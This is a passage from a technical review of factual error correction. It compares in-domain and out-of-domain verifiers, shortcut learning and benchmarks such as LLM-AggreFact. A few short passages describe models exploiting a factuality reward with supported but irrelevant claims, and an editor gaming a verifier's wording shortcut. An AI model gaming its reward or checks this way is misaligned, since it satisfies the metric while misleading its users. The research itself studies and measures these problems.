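A model can also satisfy a verifier by copying the source, since a document always entails its own sentences. Roit and colleagues found little copying. A measure similar to the average length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), summarisers copied whole sentences 71% of the time for one dataset and 98% for another. But their reward came from a model of human preferences, so the result doesn't show that an entailment score encourages copying.

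A reward for factual accuracy can also lead a model to say more. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a language model rewarded during training for the share of its claims that a verifier supported. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's, partly because the facts in them were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all the accuracy gain.

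Amatya and colleagues retrained this method with a tenth of the original training steps. They found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies and describe this as exploiting the reward. However, the share was between 36% and 46% for every method that wrote long answers, so the reward may simply have failed to discourage such claims. Another method, trained on questions with very short answers, had the highest share of supported claims of all the methods, but its biographies contained an average of only 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model.

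In legal answers, too, correction tends to improve mainly what the check measures, though the effect is milder. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) used a check that focused on citations. Correction improved the citations of three systems, while a measure of how well the answers preserved support from the law fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

Training an editor on a verifier's scores can't remove errors that the verifier doesn't detect. Human raters found unsupported content in 39 of 100 summaries from Roit and colleagues' best model. In 28 of these 39, the problem was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title that wasn't in the article. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The verifier had accepted most of these summaries, possibly because it relied on facts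 learned in training instead of on the article.

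## How do out-of-domain verifiers compare with in-domain ones?

An in-domain verifier is trained on the same kind of claims and evidence it has to judge. Most subjects have no labelled dataset as large as FEVER, so developers often have to use an out-of-domain verifier, trained on other text. In VENCE, this lowers the SARI score by only about 3 points. But out-of-domain verifiers often do far worse than in-domain ones when the task is simply to label claims, so the small drop in VENCE needs explaining.

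### VENCE with both kinds of verifier

Chen and colleagues trained a BERT and a RoBERTa verifier on each of two datasets, FEVER and MultiNLI, then ran VENCE on FECDATA with all four verifiers in turn. The FEVER verifiers are in-domain because FECDATA is derived from FEVER, while the MultiNLI verifiers are out-of-domain because MultiNLI contains no Wikipedia text.

| Training data | Verifier | Accuracy on its own test set (%) | Keep | Delete | Add | SARI |
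|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | BERT-base | 84.6 | 63.9 | 57.0 | 30.1 | 50.3 |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa-large | 90.2 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 32.2 | 52.0 |
| FEVER | BERT-base | 71.7 | 66.0 | 60.1 | 34.8 | 53.6 |
| FEVER | RoBERTa-large | 72.9 | 67.1 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 55.0 |

Verifiers trained out of domain, on MultiNLI, scored lower than those trained in domain, on FEVER, by 3.3 points with BERT and 3.0 with RoBERTa. The drop was largest in Add, at 4.7 and 3.8 points, so the out-of-domain verifiers were worst at selecting the right new words. Training data mattered about twice as much as model size. Replacing BERT with the larger RoBERTa added 1.7 points with MultiNLI and 1.4 with FEVER, and RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI still did worse than BERT trained on FEVER.

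Both out-of-domain versions of VENCE beat the best baseline that used ranking, T5MC with 20 candidates, which scored 49.2. The RoBERTa version leads by 2.8 points and the BERT version by only 1.1, but the baseline had the advantage of a FEVER-trained verifier to rank its candidates. VENCE's lead again comes entirely from Add, where even the BERT version scores 30.1, compared with the baseline's 17.1.

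The accuracy figures come from different test sets, so they don't establish that less accurate verifiers guide edits better, as the column seems to show. The MultiNLI verifiers were 84.6% and 90.2% accurate on MultiNLI, and Chen and colleagues don't report their accuracy on FEVER. Even among verifiers with the same training data, accuracy doesn't reliably predict the size of the improvement. RoBERTa was 5.6 points more accurate than BERT on MultiNLI and 1.2 points more accurate on FEVER, yet SARI rose by similar amounts.

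The comparison consists of four scores on one dataset, with no repeated runs. VENCE makes random choices, so the 1.1-point lead over the baseline could be due to chance. The 3-point drop is somewhat more reliable because it appears with both models.

VENCE had a SARI score of 39.8 without the verifier term in its energy, 50.3 with the MultiNLI BERT and 53.6 with the FEVER BERT. The out-of-domain verifier therefore gave a gain of 10.5 points, about three quarters of the 13.8 points gained with the in-domain one. This is a rough estimate because the version that scored 39.8 presumably still used the FEVER verifier's gradients to choose which words to edit. A version with no verifier at all might score lower, which would make the share larger (86% if it scored 30, for example). Three quarters of the SARI gain is also not the same as three quarters of the corrections, since SARI also rewards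 text that leaves the error in place.

### From MultiNLI to FEVER

A direct test of the same transfer gave much worse results. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation*, trained BERT on MultiNLI and had it label FEVER claims. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Training data for BERT | Supported or refuted | Supported or refuted, with fewer cues | All three labels |
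|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| MultiNLI | 61.8 | 58.7 | 40.7 |
| FEVER | 92.6 | 81.2 | 85.6 |

The MultiNLI model beat random guessing by an average of 9.3 points, and the FEVER model by 42. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to MultiNLI's lack of Wikipedia text and to its subject matter. Its pairs concern a situation described in a sentence, whereas FEVER's claims are about particular people, places and works.

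The middle column is for FEVER-Symmetric, a test set designed to remove the clues that FEVER's annotators left in their wording. One such clue is the word "not", which a model can learn to treat as a sign that a claim is probably false, without reading the evidence. The FEVER model leads the MultiNLI model by 30.8 points on the ordinary test and 22.5 on this one, so about a quarter of its lead may come from such clues. The same annotators wrote FECDATA's false claims, so some of the in-domain advantage in VENCE may also come from clues in their wording. That part of the advantage would disappear with errors that other people make.

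### Transfer across eleven datasets

Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, trained RoBERTa-large on each of eleven datasets and tested it on the others. For the eight datasets with three labels, the best out-of-domain model scored 20.8% lower on average than the in-domain one, but the loss varied widely. The table shows the macro F1 of models trained on FEVER and, where available, their macro F1 after further training on 150 examples from the test dataset's domain.

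| Test dataset | In-domain training claims | Trained on FEVER | FEVER, then 150 in-domain examples | Trained on all in-domain claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia) | 370,653 | 62.1 | | 86.8 |
| PubHealth (health news) | 8,370 | 21.6 | 40.9 | 72.1 |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 6,140 | 48.7 | 51.8 | 62.5 |
| SciFact (biomedical research) | 868 | 56.2 | 76.4 | 54.3 |

On SciFact, whose claims experts wrote from research papers, the model trained on FEVER did slightly better than the in-domain one, mainly because FEVER has about 145,000 training claims and SciFact has 868. When Pan and colleagues limited every dataset to 800 examples, the FEVER model's score on SciFact fell to 19.6. A large out-of-domain dataset can train a better verifier than a small in-domain one, and combining them can work better still. A model trained on FEVER and then on 150 SciFact examples scored 76.4,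 compared with 33.4 for one trained on the 150 examples alone.

PubHealth is the exception, as training on FEVER first was slightly worse than using the 150 PubHealth examples alone, which gave 43.6. Only 4% of PubHealth's claims lack enough information, compared with 26% in FEVER, and its evidence consists of journalists' verdicts almost four times as long as FEVER's evidence sentences.

A verifier can be out-of-domain even when the subject matter hasn't changed. VitaminC also comes from Wikipedia, yet the FEVER model scored 24.7 points below the in-domain model on it. Pan and colleagues also made two versions of FEVER with the same claims, one with single sentences as evidence and one with whole paragraphs. On the paragraph version, a model trained on sentences scored 55.6, while a model trained on paragraphs scored 85.6. Conversely, new subject matter can be harmless if the format stays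 the same. *HALT* (2026) describes a verifier for search agents that was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia pages. It scored 0.930 on new HotpotQA questions and 0.940 on 2Wiki, a similar dataset whose pages are almost entirely different but whose labels were made by the same procedure.

Few verifiers used in practice are as far out of domain as a model trained only on MultiNLI is on FECDATA. For example, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a public model trained on five NLI datasets, including MultiNLI and a version of FEVER, and does not train it further for the texts it checks.

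### Shortcuts that don't transfer

A high in-domain score is a poor guide to transfer if the verifier achieved it through a shortcut. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) found one in SciFact, where claims labelled as lacking enough information come with no evidence and all other claims come with some. A model can therefore identify these claims by their missing evidence, and every model Kumar trained on SciFact scored a perfect F1 on that label. In HealthVer, a dataset based on real health questions, claims with this label come with relevant but inconclusive evidence. Kumar trained models on 1,008 examples from one dataset or the other and tested them on both.

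| Verifier | Macro F1 on SciFact | Macro F1 on HealthVer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B trained on SciFact | 88.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B trained on HealthVer | 69.3 | 65.2 |
| BioLinkBERT trained on SciFact | 87.5 | 31.5 |
| BioLinkBERT trained on HealthVer | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o without training | 85.6 | 53.2 |

The Mistral verifier trained on SciFact scored an F1 of only 20.1 on HealthVer claims without enough information to verify. This weakness is dangerous for correction, where inconclusive evidence is usually on topic, as it is in HealthVer.

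Kumar concludes that models trained on HealthVer transfer well but models trained on SciFact don't. The contrast is weaker when models are compared on the same test, where the in-domain Mistral leads the out-of-domain one by 19.1 points on SciFact and 20.8 on HealthVer. Part of the apparent difference is probably due to HealthVer being the harder test, since GPT-4o, which Kumar trained on neither dataset, scored 32.4 points lower on it than on SciFact. GPT-4o also scored between the in-domain and out-of-domain Mistral on both tests, although its gap to the in-domain model on SciFact could be due to chance.

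A similar shortcut may explain why the verifier in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) failed completely to transfer to SciFact. It was trained on HaluEval, in which ChatGPT wrote the false answers. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that it ranks a random false text as more suspicious than a random true one, was 0.977 on HaluEval but 0.515 on SciFact, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Its accuracy on SciFact was 34.9% and its F1 was 0.517, exactly what it would get by calling every claim false.

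When Chundru and Biswas withheld the evidence for HaluEval's question-answering items, the F1 score fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The verifier had evidently learned to spot most of ChatGPT's false answers without checking them against the evidence. The SciFact result is too poor to be bad luck, even though the test had only 106 examples. SciFact's claims also aren't simply too technical for a verifier without medical training. In Pan and colleagues' 2023 study, a model trained on FEVER reached a macro F1 of 87.4 when it only had to separate SciFact's supported claims from its refuted ones.

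### Law and other languages

In law, small NLI models transfer poorly. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) cites a DeBERTa model, trained on MultiNLI and a similar dataset, that was 66.3% accurate on an entailment task about statutes, although such models exceed 90% on general benchmarks. Large language models seem to need less legal training. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven of them complete decisions of New York's highest court and asked whether each decision supported a one-line description of it. Accuracy without any examples was as high as 97%.

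The models still wrongly accepted some claims, and they detected missing support less reliably than contradiction. Their performance dropped most on claims citing a plausible precedent that the decision never mentions. An editor could easily introduce such an error, since nothing in the decision contradicts it. A language model wrote both the true and false test claims from 85 decisions, so lawyers' own mistakes might be harder to catch.

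A change of language can also make a verifier out-of-domain. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), models trained on English often transfer poorly to other languages, and some languages have less evidence available. *ORBIT* (2026) measures the effect of evidence language on Qwen3-VL, a small model that checks claims against text and images. With English claims, the model was 55.0% accurate when the evidence was in English, 53.6% in Spanish, 43.2% in Welsh and 37.0% in Tigrinya. The loss was small for Spanish, which has plenty of training text, and much larger for Welsh and Tigrinya, which have less.

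A verifier trained on data translated into the target language can do worse than one trained on claims in other languages. *FactNet* (2026) trained a verifier on claims in ten languages and tested it on claims in seven others, including Arabic, Hindi and Polish, where its macro F1 was between 0.44 and 0.48. An identical model trained on machine translations into each target language scored 0.35 to 0.42. The comparison doesn't include a verifier trained on original claims in the target languages, so it doesn't show how much worse either model is than an in-domain one.

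### How a weak classifier could still guide edits

A MultiNLI verifier barely beats guessing on FEVER, yet it helps VENCE considerably. Nobody has directly tested why, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

The most likely explanation is that VENCE needs a good ratio between two sentences' scores, not correct labels. Suppose an out-of-domain verifier gives "One True Thing is a German film" a support score of 0.03 and "One True Thing is an American film" 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejects both, so it classifies only one of the two correctly, no better than chance. But the correction's score is ten times as high, which lowers the verifier's energy term by 2.3. That more than outweighs the penalty for changing two words, so the correction has the lower total energy if the sentences are equally fluent.

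Chundru and Biswas provide some support for this explanation. A DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI was exactly 50% accurate on HaluEval, but its AUROC was 0.65, so its scores contained information that its labels didn't. VENCE's comparisons may be easier, because the two sentences share the same evidence and differ by only a word or a name. If the verifier underrates everything about films, for example, it underrates both versions, and most of the error cancels out.

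Macro F1 also penalises mistakes that don't affect VENCE. VENCE uses only the probability of support, so it doesn't matter whether the verifier labels a false claim refuted or unproven. Out-of-domain verifiers often confuse these two labels. In Pan and colleagues' 2023 study, the FEVER model scored 56.2 on SciFact with all three labels but 87.4 with only supported and refuted claims. Label confusion can't fully explain the MultiNLI result, since the transfer to FEVER was also weak with two labels.

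The rest of VENCE was also in-domain in all four experiments, since its T5 model was trained on supported claims from FECDATA. A weak verifier may be enough to choose among proposals that are already sensible.

One could test the first explanation by counting how often each verifier scores a reference correction in FECDATA above the false claim. If the MultiNLI verifiers scored the correction higher nearly as often as the FEVER ones, their poor labels would hardly affect VENCE, though they would still make poor gates.

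This tolerance for weak verifiers has limits. The HaluEval verifier had an AUROC of 0.515 on SciFact, so its scores barely distinguished true claims from false ones. In *The student becomes the master*, Ashok, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) ran VENCE on scientific claims, and human raters judged only 7.6% of its outputs correct on SciFact, 3.7% on SciFact-Open and 1.2% on CovidFact. The researchers suggest that this may be because VENCE's verifier lacked scientific training.

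Their other measurements fit this suggestion. VENCE's SARI score on SciFact was 77.5, which is easy to reach by changing very little, and according to a model that compares meanings, VENCE's outputs mostly meant the same as the false claims. VENCE should behave this way if its verifier can't distinguish a false claim from its correction. For example, if both have a support score of 0.30, the original has the lower energy because it has no changed words, and VENCE returns it unless the correction is much more fluent. The editor may also be partly responsible. If it was VENCE's published T5 model, it was trained to fill gaps in claims about Wikipedia subjects, not in sentences about proteins.

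### Adapting a verifier to biomedical claims

Huang and colleagues noticed early in their experiments that ZeroFEC corrected biomedical claims badly. They trained its question-answering model and DocNLI verifier further, for up to 5,000 steps, on PubMedQA and BioASQ, two sets of biomedical questions. Neither set contains pairs of false and corrected claims. The table compares ZeroFEC before and after this training, with human ratings for 40 SciFact claims and 100 FEVER claims.

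| | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | FEVER, before | FEVER, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | 29.67 | 31.93 | 39.16 | 40.65 |
| Faithful to the evidence (%) | 41.3 | 62.8 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| Intelligible (%) | 82.6 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 89.3 |

SARI rose by only 2.3 points on SciFact, but the share of faithful outputs rose by half. With 40 claims, the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The biomedical training also slightly improved faithfulness on FEVER's Wikipedia claims, although fewer outputs were intelligible.

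In one example, adapting the verifier, DocNLI, fixed an error in ZeroFEC's output. The false claim was that the protein clathrin stabilizes the spindle fiber apparatus during anaphase (the apparatus separates chromosomes in a dividing cell). The evidence indicated mitosis, the whole process that includes anaphase. ZeroFEC produced the same question, the right answer and a good correction both before and after the adaptation. But the original DocNLI gave a higher score to a candidate that still contained "anaphase", so ZeroFEC output that one. The adapted DocNLI ranked the good correction first.

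In this case the verifier alone made the difference, but it may not account for the whole improvement in the table. The question-answering model had the same extra training, and Huang and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately.

It may also help to start from a model pretrained on text from the right field. Chundru and Biswas trained two models on the same 484 SciFact examples. PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical papers, reached an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.582 for the general DeBERTa. In Pan and colleagues' 2023 study, a biomedical version of BERT improved transfer to climate, science and health claims by an average of 21.4%. But model size can matter more. After training on FEVER, the general but much larger RoBERTa scored 56.2 on SciFact, compared with 38.4 for the biomedical BERT.

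### Generating in-domain claims

Another option is to have a program write in-domain claims and train the verifier on those. Pan and colleagues' 2021 system, QACG, starts with a passage of evidence and picks out a name or number. One model writes a question to which it is the answer, and a second turns question and answer into a sentence. The label depends on the answer:

- The right answer produces a supported claim. From a passage about city rankings, QACG wrote that Budapest is the most liveable city in central Europe.
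- A similar but wrong answer produces a refuted claim, such as one that Budapest is the most liveable city in Asia.
- A question from elsewhere in the same article produces a claim without enough information. That Budapest is the capital of Hungary is true, but the passage doesn't mention it.

The third type is particularly useful for correction because it teaches the verifier to reject true statements that the evidence doesn't support. Trained without human-written claims, BERT scored 55.9 on FEVER's three labels, compared with 40.7 after training on MultiNLI and 85.6 after training on FEVER. On FEVER-Symmetric, it scored 72.9, much closer to the FEVER-trained model's 81.2.

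QACG generates simpler claims than people write. Pan and colleagues found that 38% of a sample of FEVER's supported claims required common sense or outside knowledge. For example, FEVER counts a sentence about Slovenia joining the European Union as support for the claim that the country uses the euro. Generated claims work well for initial training, before a model learns from a small amount of human-labelled data. With 50 labelled claims per class, a RoBERTa model scored 78.6 on FEVER-Symmetric if it was first trained on QACG's claims and 52.9 if it wasn't.

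The 2023 study trained a generator on FEVER to write claims with a requested label, then used it to write claims from evidence in other datasets. Training on these generated claims instead of directly on FEVER raised the score on PubHealth from 21.6 to 69.8 but lowered it slightly on SciFact, from 56.2 to 54.6. About 30% of the generated claims didn't match their labels. This may be why, once 150 in-domain examples were available for SciFact, training first on real FEVER claims scored 76.4, compared with 59.0 for training first on generated ones.

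Newer language models make this possible on a far larger scale. In *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote claims from a million biomedical articles. A search system paired each claim with related articles, and several language models voted on whether each article supported it. In a sample of 100 pairs, the vote agreed with a panel of human annotators 87 times on whether the article supported, contradicted or left open the claim. Jin and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1.5 million of these pairs.

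After training, average accuracy on five biomedical datasets rose from 51.1% to 72.8% for one small model and from 51.5% to 73.2% for the other. Much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%. The small models had seen none of the five datasets' claims in training, and excluding articles that appeared in both the training and test data hardly changed the results. But some of the gain surely came from learning the task rather than the subject. Separating the two effects would require training the same models on 1.5 million general claims.

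### Correcting scientific claims without a verifier

Ashok and colleagues avoid needing a scientific verifier by training an editor. Their system, SciFix, takes supported claims from a verification dataset and has GPT-3.5 make them false, much as PivotFEC does for Wikipedia claims. GPT-3.5 also explains why each original claim is true. A small T5 model first reads scientific abstracts to learn the vocabulary, then learns to turn the false claims back into the true ones and explain the correction. As SciFix writes, a classifier steers it away from sentences that mean the same as the false claim, but this classifier isn't a verifier because it doesn't read the evidence.

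Raters judged whether each output was true according to the evidence and still about the subject of the original claim. The last row is for a version of SciFix trained without CovidFact claims.

| System | SciFact (% correct) | SciFact-Open (% correct) | CovidFact (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENCE | 7.6 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| ZeroFEC | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3.5 with two examples | 58.7 | 61.1 | 64.6 |
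| SciFix | 84.7 | 77.8 | 72.8 |
| SciFix without CovidFact | 87.5 | 80.0 | 59.3 |

The test favoured SciFix, because GPT-3.5 had produced the false claims in the same way as those in SciFix's training data. Three of the six raters had also co-written the study, though they didn't know which system had written each output. ZeroFEC's 6.3% on SciFact is far below the 41.3% that Huang and colleagues' raters considered faithful. This is probably partly because their test included claims that were already true, which a system could get right by leaving them alone.

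SciFix averaged 80.5% on refuted claims from the original SciFact dataset, compared with 74.7% for GPT-3.5 with examples. The raters agreed so little that Ashok and colleagues don't consider either system better. They didn't include VENCE in this second test.

SciFix still requires in-domain data, since it learns from claims people have labelled as supported. It also has no verifier to check separately whether a claim needs correcting. It returned 65.8% of already true claims word for word and altered the rest, although some of the alterations may have been harmless. The editor is also less accurate outside its training domains. When CovidFact was left out of its training data, SciFix's accuracy on that dataset fell from 72.8% to 59.3%, below that of GPT-3.5 with two examples.

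## What makes a verifier better at guiding edits?

Training on the right kind of text makes a verifier better at labelling claims, but guiding edits differs from labelling in three ways. First, an editor compares sentences that differ by only a word or two, such as "One True Thing is a German film" and "One True Thing is an American film", so a verifier that relies on general similarity to the evidence will score them about the same. Second, the verifier has to base the difference in scores on the evidence, not on how plausible each sentence sounds. Third, a system like VENCE needs the size of the scores to be meaningful.

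Researchers have tried to improve verifiers by changing their training data, their thresholds and the number of models that judge each claim. Nearly all of this work evaluates verdicts on fixed claims, not the quality of the resulting edits.

### Judging a claim without reading the evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims with the evidence removed. It still chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa did about as well, and reached 79.1% when it only had to separate supported claims from refuted ones. Adding the evidence raised that figure by only 13 points, to 92.2%.

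Most of the clues are in the wording. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of those of "yet to" are in refuted claims. Knowledge of the world seems to matter less. When Schuster and colleagues replaced a simpler model's pretrained word representations with random ones, its accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%.

An editor could exploit such a verifier because the editor keeps any change that raises the score. Suppose the true claim is "One True Thing is not a 1989 film". A verifier that has learned to score sentences with "not" lower might give it a support score of 0.20 and give "One True Thing is a 1989 film" 0.60. Deleting "not" lowers VENCE's verifier term by ln 3, or 1.10, and raises the distance term by 1. If the two sentences are equally fluent, VENCE favors the false one. An editor trained on the verifier's scores could also learn to write "lost" instead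 of "did not win", which raises the score without changing the meaning.

Tests on FECDATA might not reveal the problem, because deleting "not" is often the right correction there. When neither version contains a telltale phrase, as with "German" and "American", a verifier that ignores the evidence gives the editor no useful guidance.

Schuster and colleagues built the FEVER-Symmetric test set to measure how much verifiers rely on a claim's wording instead of the evidence. They took a pair such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence describing him as English, then wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call him American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two refuted pairs. Every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a verifier that reads only the claim can't exceed 50% accuracy. The design also resembles editing, because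 the same evidence appears with two nearly identical claims that have opposite labels. BERT scored 86.2% on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims, but 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

One remedy is to change how much each training example counts. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to claims whose label differs from the one their telltale phrase usually signals, such as supported claims with "did not". This raised BERT's score on the new pairs to 61.6% and lowered its ordinary score to 84.6%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) describes a method that uses a small, weak model to pick up the shortcuts, so that the main model learns more from the remaining examples. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on the symmetric test but fell by 3.6 points on FEVER. Both methods modestly improved verdicts, but neither study tested corrections.

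### Evidence that differs in one fact

Changing the training examples has worked better. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built the VitaminC dataset from Wikipedia's revision history. Annotators looked at about 305,000 revised sentences and found that 35% of the revisions changed a fact. For each of these, they tried to write two claims, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. For example, when a revision raised the Prius sales figure from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, they wrote one claim that put sales below 5 million and another that put them above.

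A verifier can't infer the label from the claim alone, because the same claim is true with one version of the sentence and false with the other. The annotators also avoided copying exact figures, so that a verifier couldn't succeed by matching words. Applying a similar procedure to FEVER claims, with invented changes to the evidence, brought the total to nearly 489,000 claim-evidence pairs.

The table gives the accuracy of ALBERT-xlarge, a relative of BERT, after training on different data. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims whose verdict changed when the evidence did.

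| Training data | FEVER (%) | FEVER-Symmetric (%) | Claims written to fool verifiers (%) | Real Wikipedia revisions (%) | Verdict changed with the evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 58.6 | 64.6 |
| FEVER and MultiNLI | 96.8 | 89.8 | 70.0 | 61.2 | 70.4 |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1 | 94.8 | 80.9 | 88.9 | 90.9 |

A verifier trained on FEVER is 96.5% accurate on FEVER, but it keeps the same verdict in more than a third of cases where the evidence has changed. Adding VitaminC to the training data reduces this to 9% and barely lowers its accuracy on FEVER. Adding MultiNLI helped much less, so more data alone doesn't explain the gain. Schuster and colleagues also held the training set at 100,000 examples and varied only the mixture. Models trained on a larger share of VitaminC did better on FEVER-Symmetric and on the claims written to fool verifiers.

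These gains are in verdicts, but two further experiments are closer to editing. In the first, a masker like the one Shah and colleagues built had to find the words in a Wikipedia sentence that determine the verdict. Training it on the words that real editors had changed raised its F1 score against human annotations from 37.3 to 47.4. A better masker should mask fewer correct words, but the researchers didn't use it to produce rewrites.

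In the second experiment, a language model revised outdated sentences to agree with a new claim. Human raters found that 83.2% of its revisions supported the claim, whereas the VitaminC verifier accepted 76.3%. The verifier only scored the finished revisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether using it to guide the edits would have improved them.

### Training a verifier to notice missing support

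VitaminC mostly teaches a verifier to notice a wrong detail. An editor can also add a detail that the evidence never mentions, or combine facts from different parts of a document incorrectly. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a way to create training examples for these cases:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
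3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all these sentences in other words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the sentences left out. A document stays in the dataset as an unsupporting example if a separate check confirms that the fact no longer follows.
5. The researchers recombine the facts into shorter claims, some of which the incomplete documents still support.

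Suppose one sentence in a document says that One True Thing came out in the same year as Saving Private Ryan, and another says that Saving Private Ryan came out in 1998. Together, they support the claim that One True Thing came out in 1998. Without the second sentence, the document still discusses the release of One True Thing but no longer supports the date. Some FEVER verifiers learn to recognise missing support only from irrelevant text, and examples like this one address that weakness.

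A second method starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time to see which facts in the summary lose their support.

The two methods produced only 14,000 examples. The training set for a 770-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 combined these with 21,000 examples from ANLI, a set of NLI problems that people wrote to mislead existing models. The resulting model scored 74.7 on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, compared with 61.4 for the same Flan-T5 trained on all of ANLI and 75.3 for a prompted GPT-4. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 test claims cost about 24 cents with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. A system that checks every proposed edit needs many verdicts per claim, so guiding edits may be affordable with the small model but not with GPT-4.

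Creating examples in the same way for a particular field can also help. In *FISCAL* (2025), training a larger MiniCheck model further on synthetic financial claims raised its F1 score on one financial dataset from 53.1 to 60.7.

*MiniCheck* also tested splitting each claim into facts, checking them separately and accepting the claim only if every fact passed. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points and the Flan-T5 model's fell by 1.4, so the paper advises against the extra computation. Splitting could still help with editing, because counting the supported facts would give partial credit to a claim with one of its two errors corrected. VENCE's verifier isn't designed to give partial credit, and *MiniCheck* tested only the all-or-nothing rule.

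### What LLM-AggreFact measures

LLM-AggreFact combines existing datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a sentence. Language models wrote most of the sentences, and nobody inserted errors into them. The original benchmark had ten datasets, and an eleventh arrived with the public ranking, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets. If a verifier accepts supported claims at rate $t$ and unsupported ones at rate $f$, its balanced accuracy is

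$$\frac{t + (1 - f)}{2}$$

This depends on the difference between $t$ and $f$, whereas the precision ceiling depends on their ratio. The benchmark doesn't test whether a verifier scores a correction above the false claim it replaces.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) provides the figures needed to compare the two measures. Their system, which their company sells, combines three models from different providers, whose names they keep secret. Two are decision models, a type introduced in 2026 that answers closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. The third is a general frontier model. The table's first three columns come from a sample of 2,992 claims, and the last applies the ceiling formula to the same rates.

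| Verifier | Supported claims accepted (%) | Unsupported claims accepted (%) | Balanced accuracy | Ceiling if 30% of rewrites are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5 | 32.2 | 78.7 | 54 |
| Decision model B | 89.0 | 33.4 | 77.8 | 53 |
| General model | 79.7 | 20.5 | 79.6 | 62 |
| GauntletScore | 82.5 | 22.5 | 80.0 | 61 |

The general model's balanced accuracy is only one point higher than decision model A's, but its ceiling is eight points higher. These rates come from ordinary claims, so they may not hold for rewrites.

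### Trained verifiers against prompted models

On 15 November 2026, the highest published score on LLM-AggreFact was 79.5, for nimble-v4-max, a decision model with 27 billion parameters. A version with 9 billion scored 77.8. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 75.9 and GPT-4o-mini at 74.0. Hobbs and Hinson's general model, prompted with a single instruction, scored 79.6 on their sample. Trained verifiers of moderate size therefore perform about as well as a current frontier model on this task. The top five are within one point of each other, and Hobbs and Hinson's own score has a 95% confidence interval two points wide, so the scores don't reliably establish an exact order.

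Trained verifiers also have a practical advantage. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, distinguish verifiers that output a score from those that write a judgement or critique. VENCE needs both a score and gradients, and commercial models don't usually provide gradients.

Errors in the human labels make small differences even harder to interpret. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They picked out 344 in which a language model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that three automatic judges approved. People then checked these and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the 1,749. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced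 the examples first.

After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The procedure may favour large language models somewhat, since the researchers looked for wrong labels only where such models disagreed with them. They excluded the four models that had flagged these cases from the ranking, but the remaining models may make similar judgements.

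The benchmark's AggreFact-CNN dataset of news article summaries was particularly unreliable. The number of its examples in the sample that were unsupported fell from 47 to 21. GauntletScore has its largest lead over decision model A, 9.3 points, on this dataset, but the full test includes only 57 unsupported claims from it. Without AggreFact-CNN, the average lead falls from 1.7 points to 0.9.

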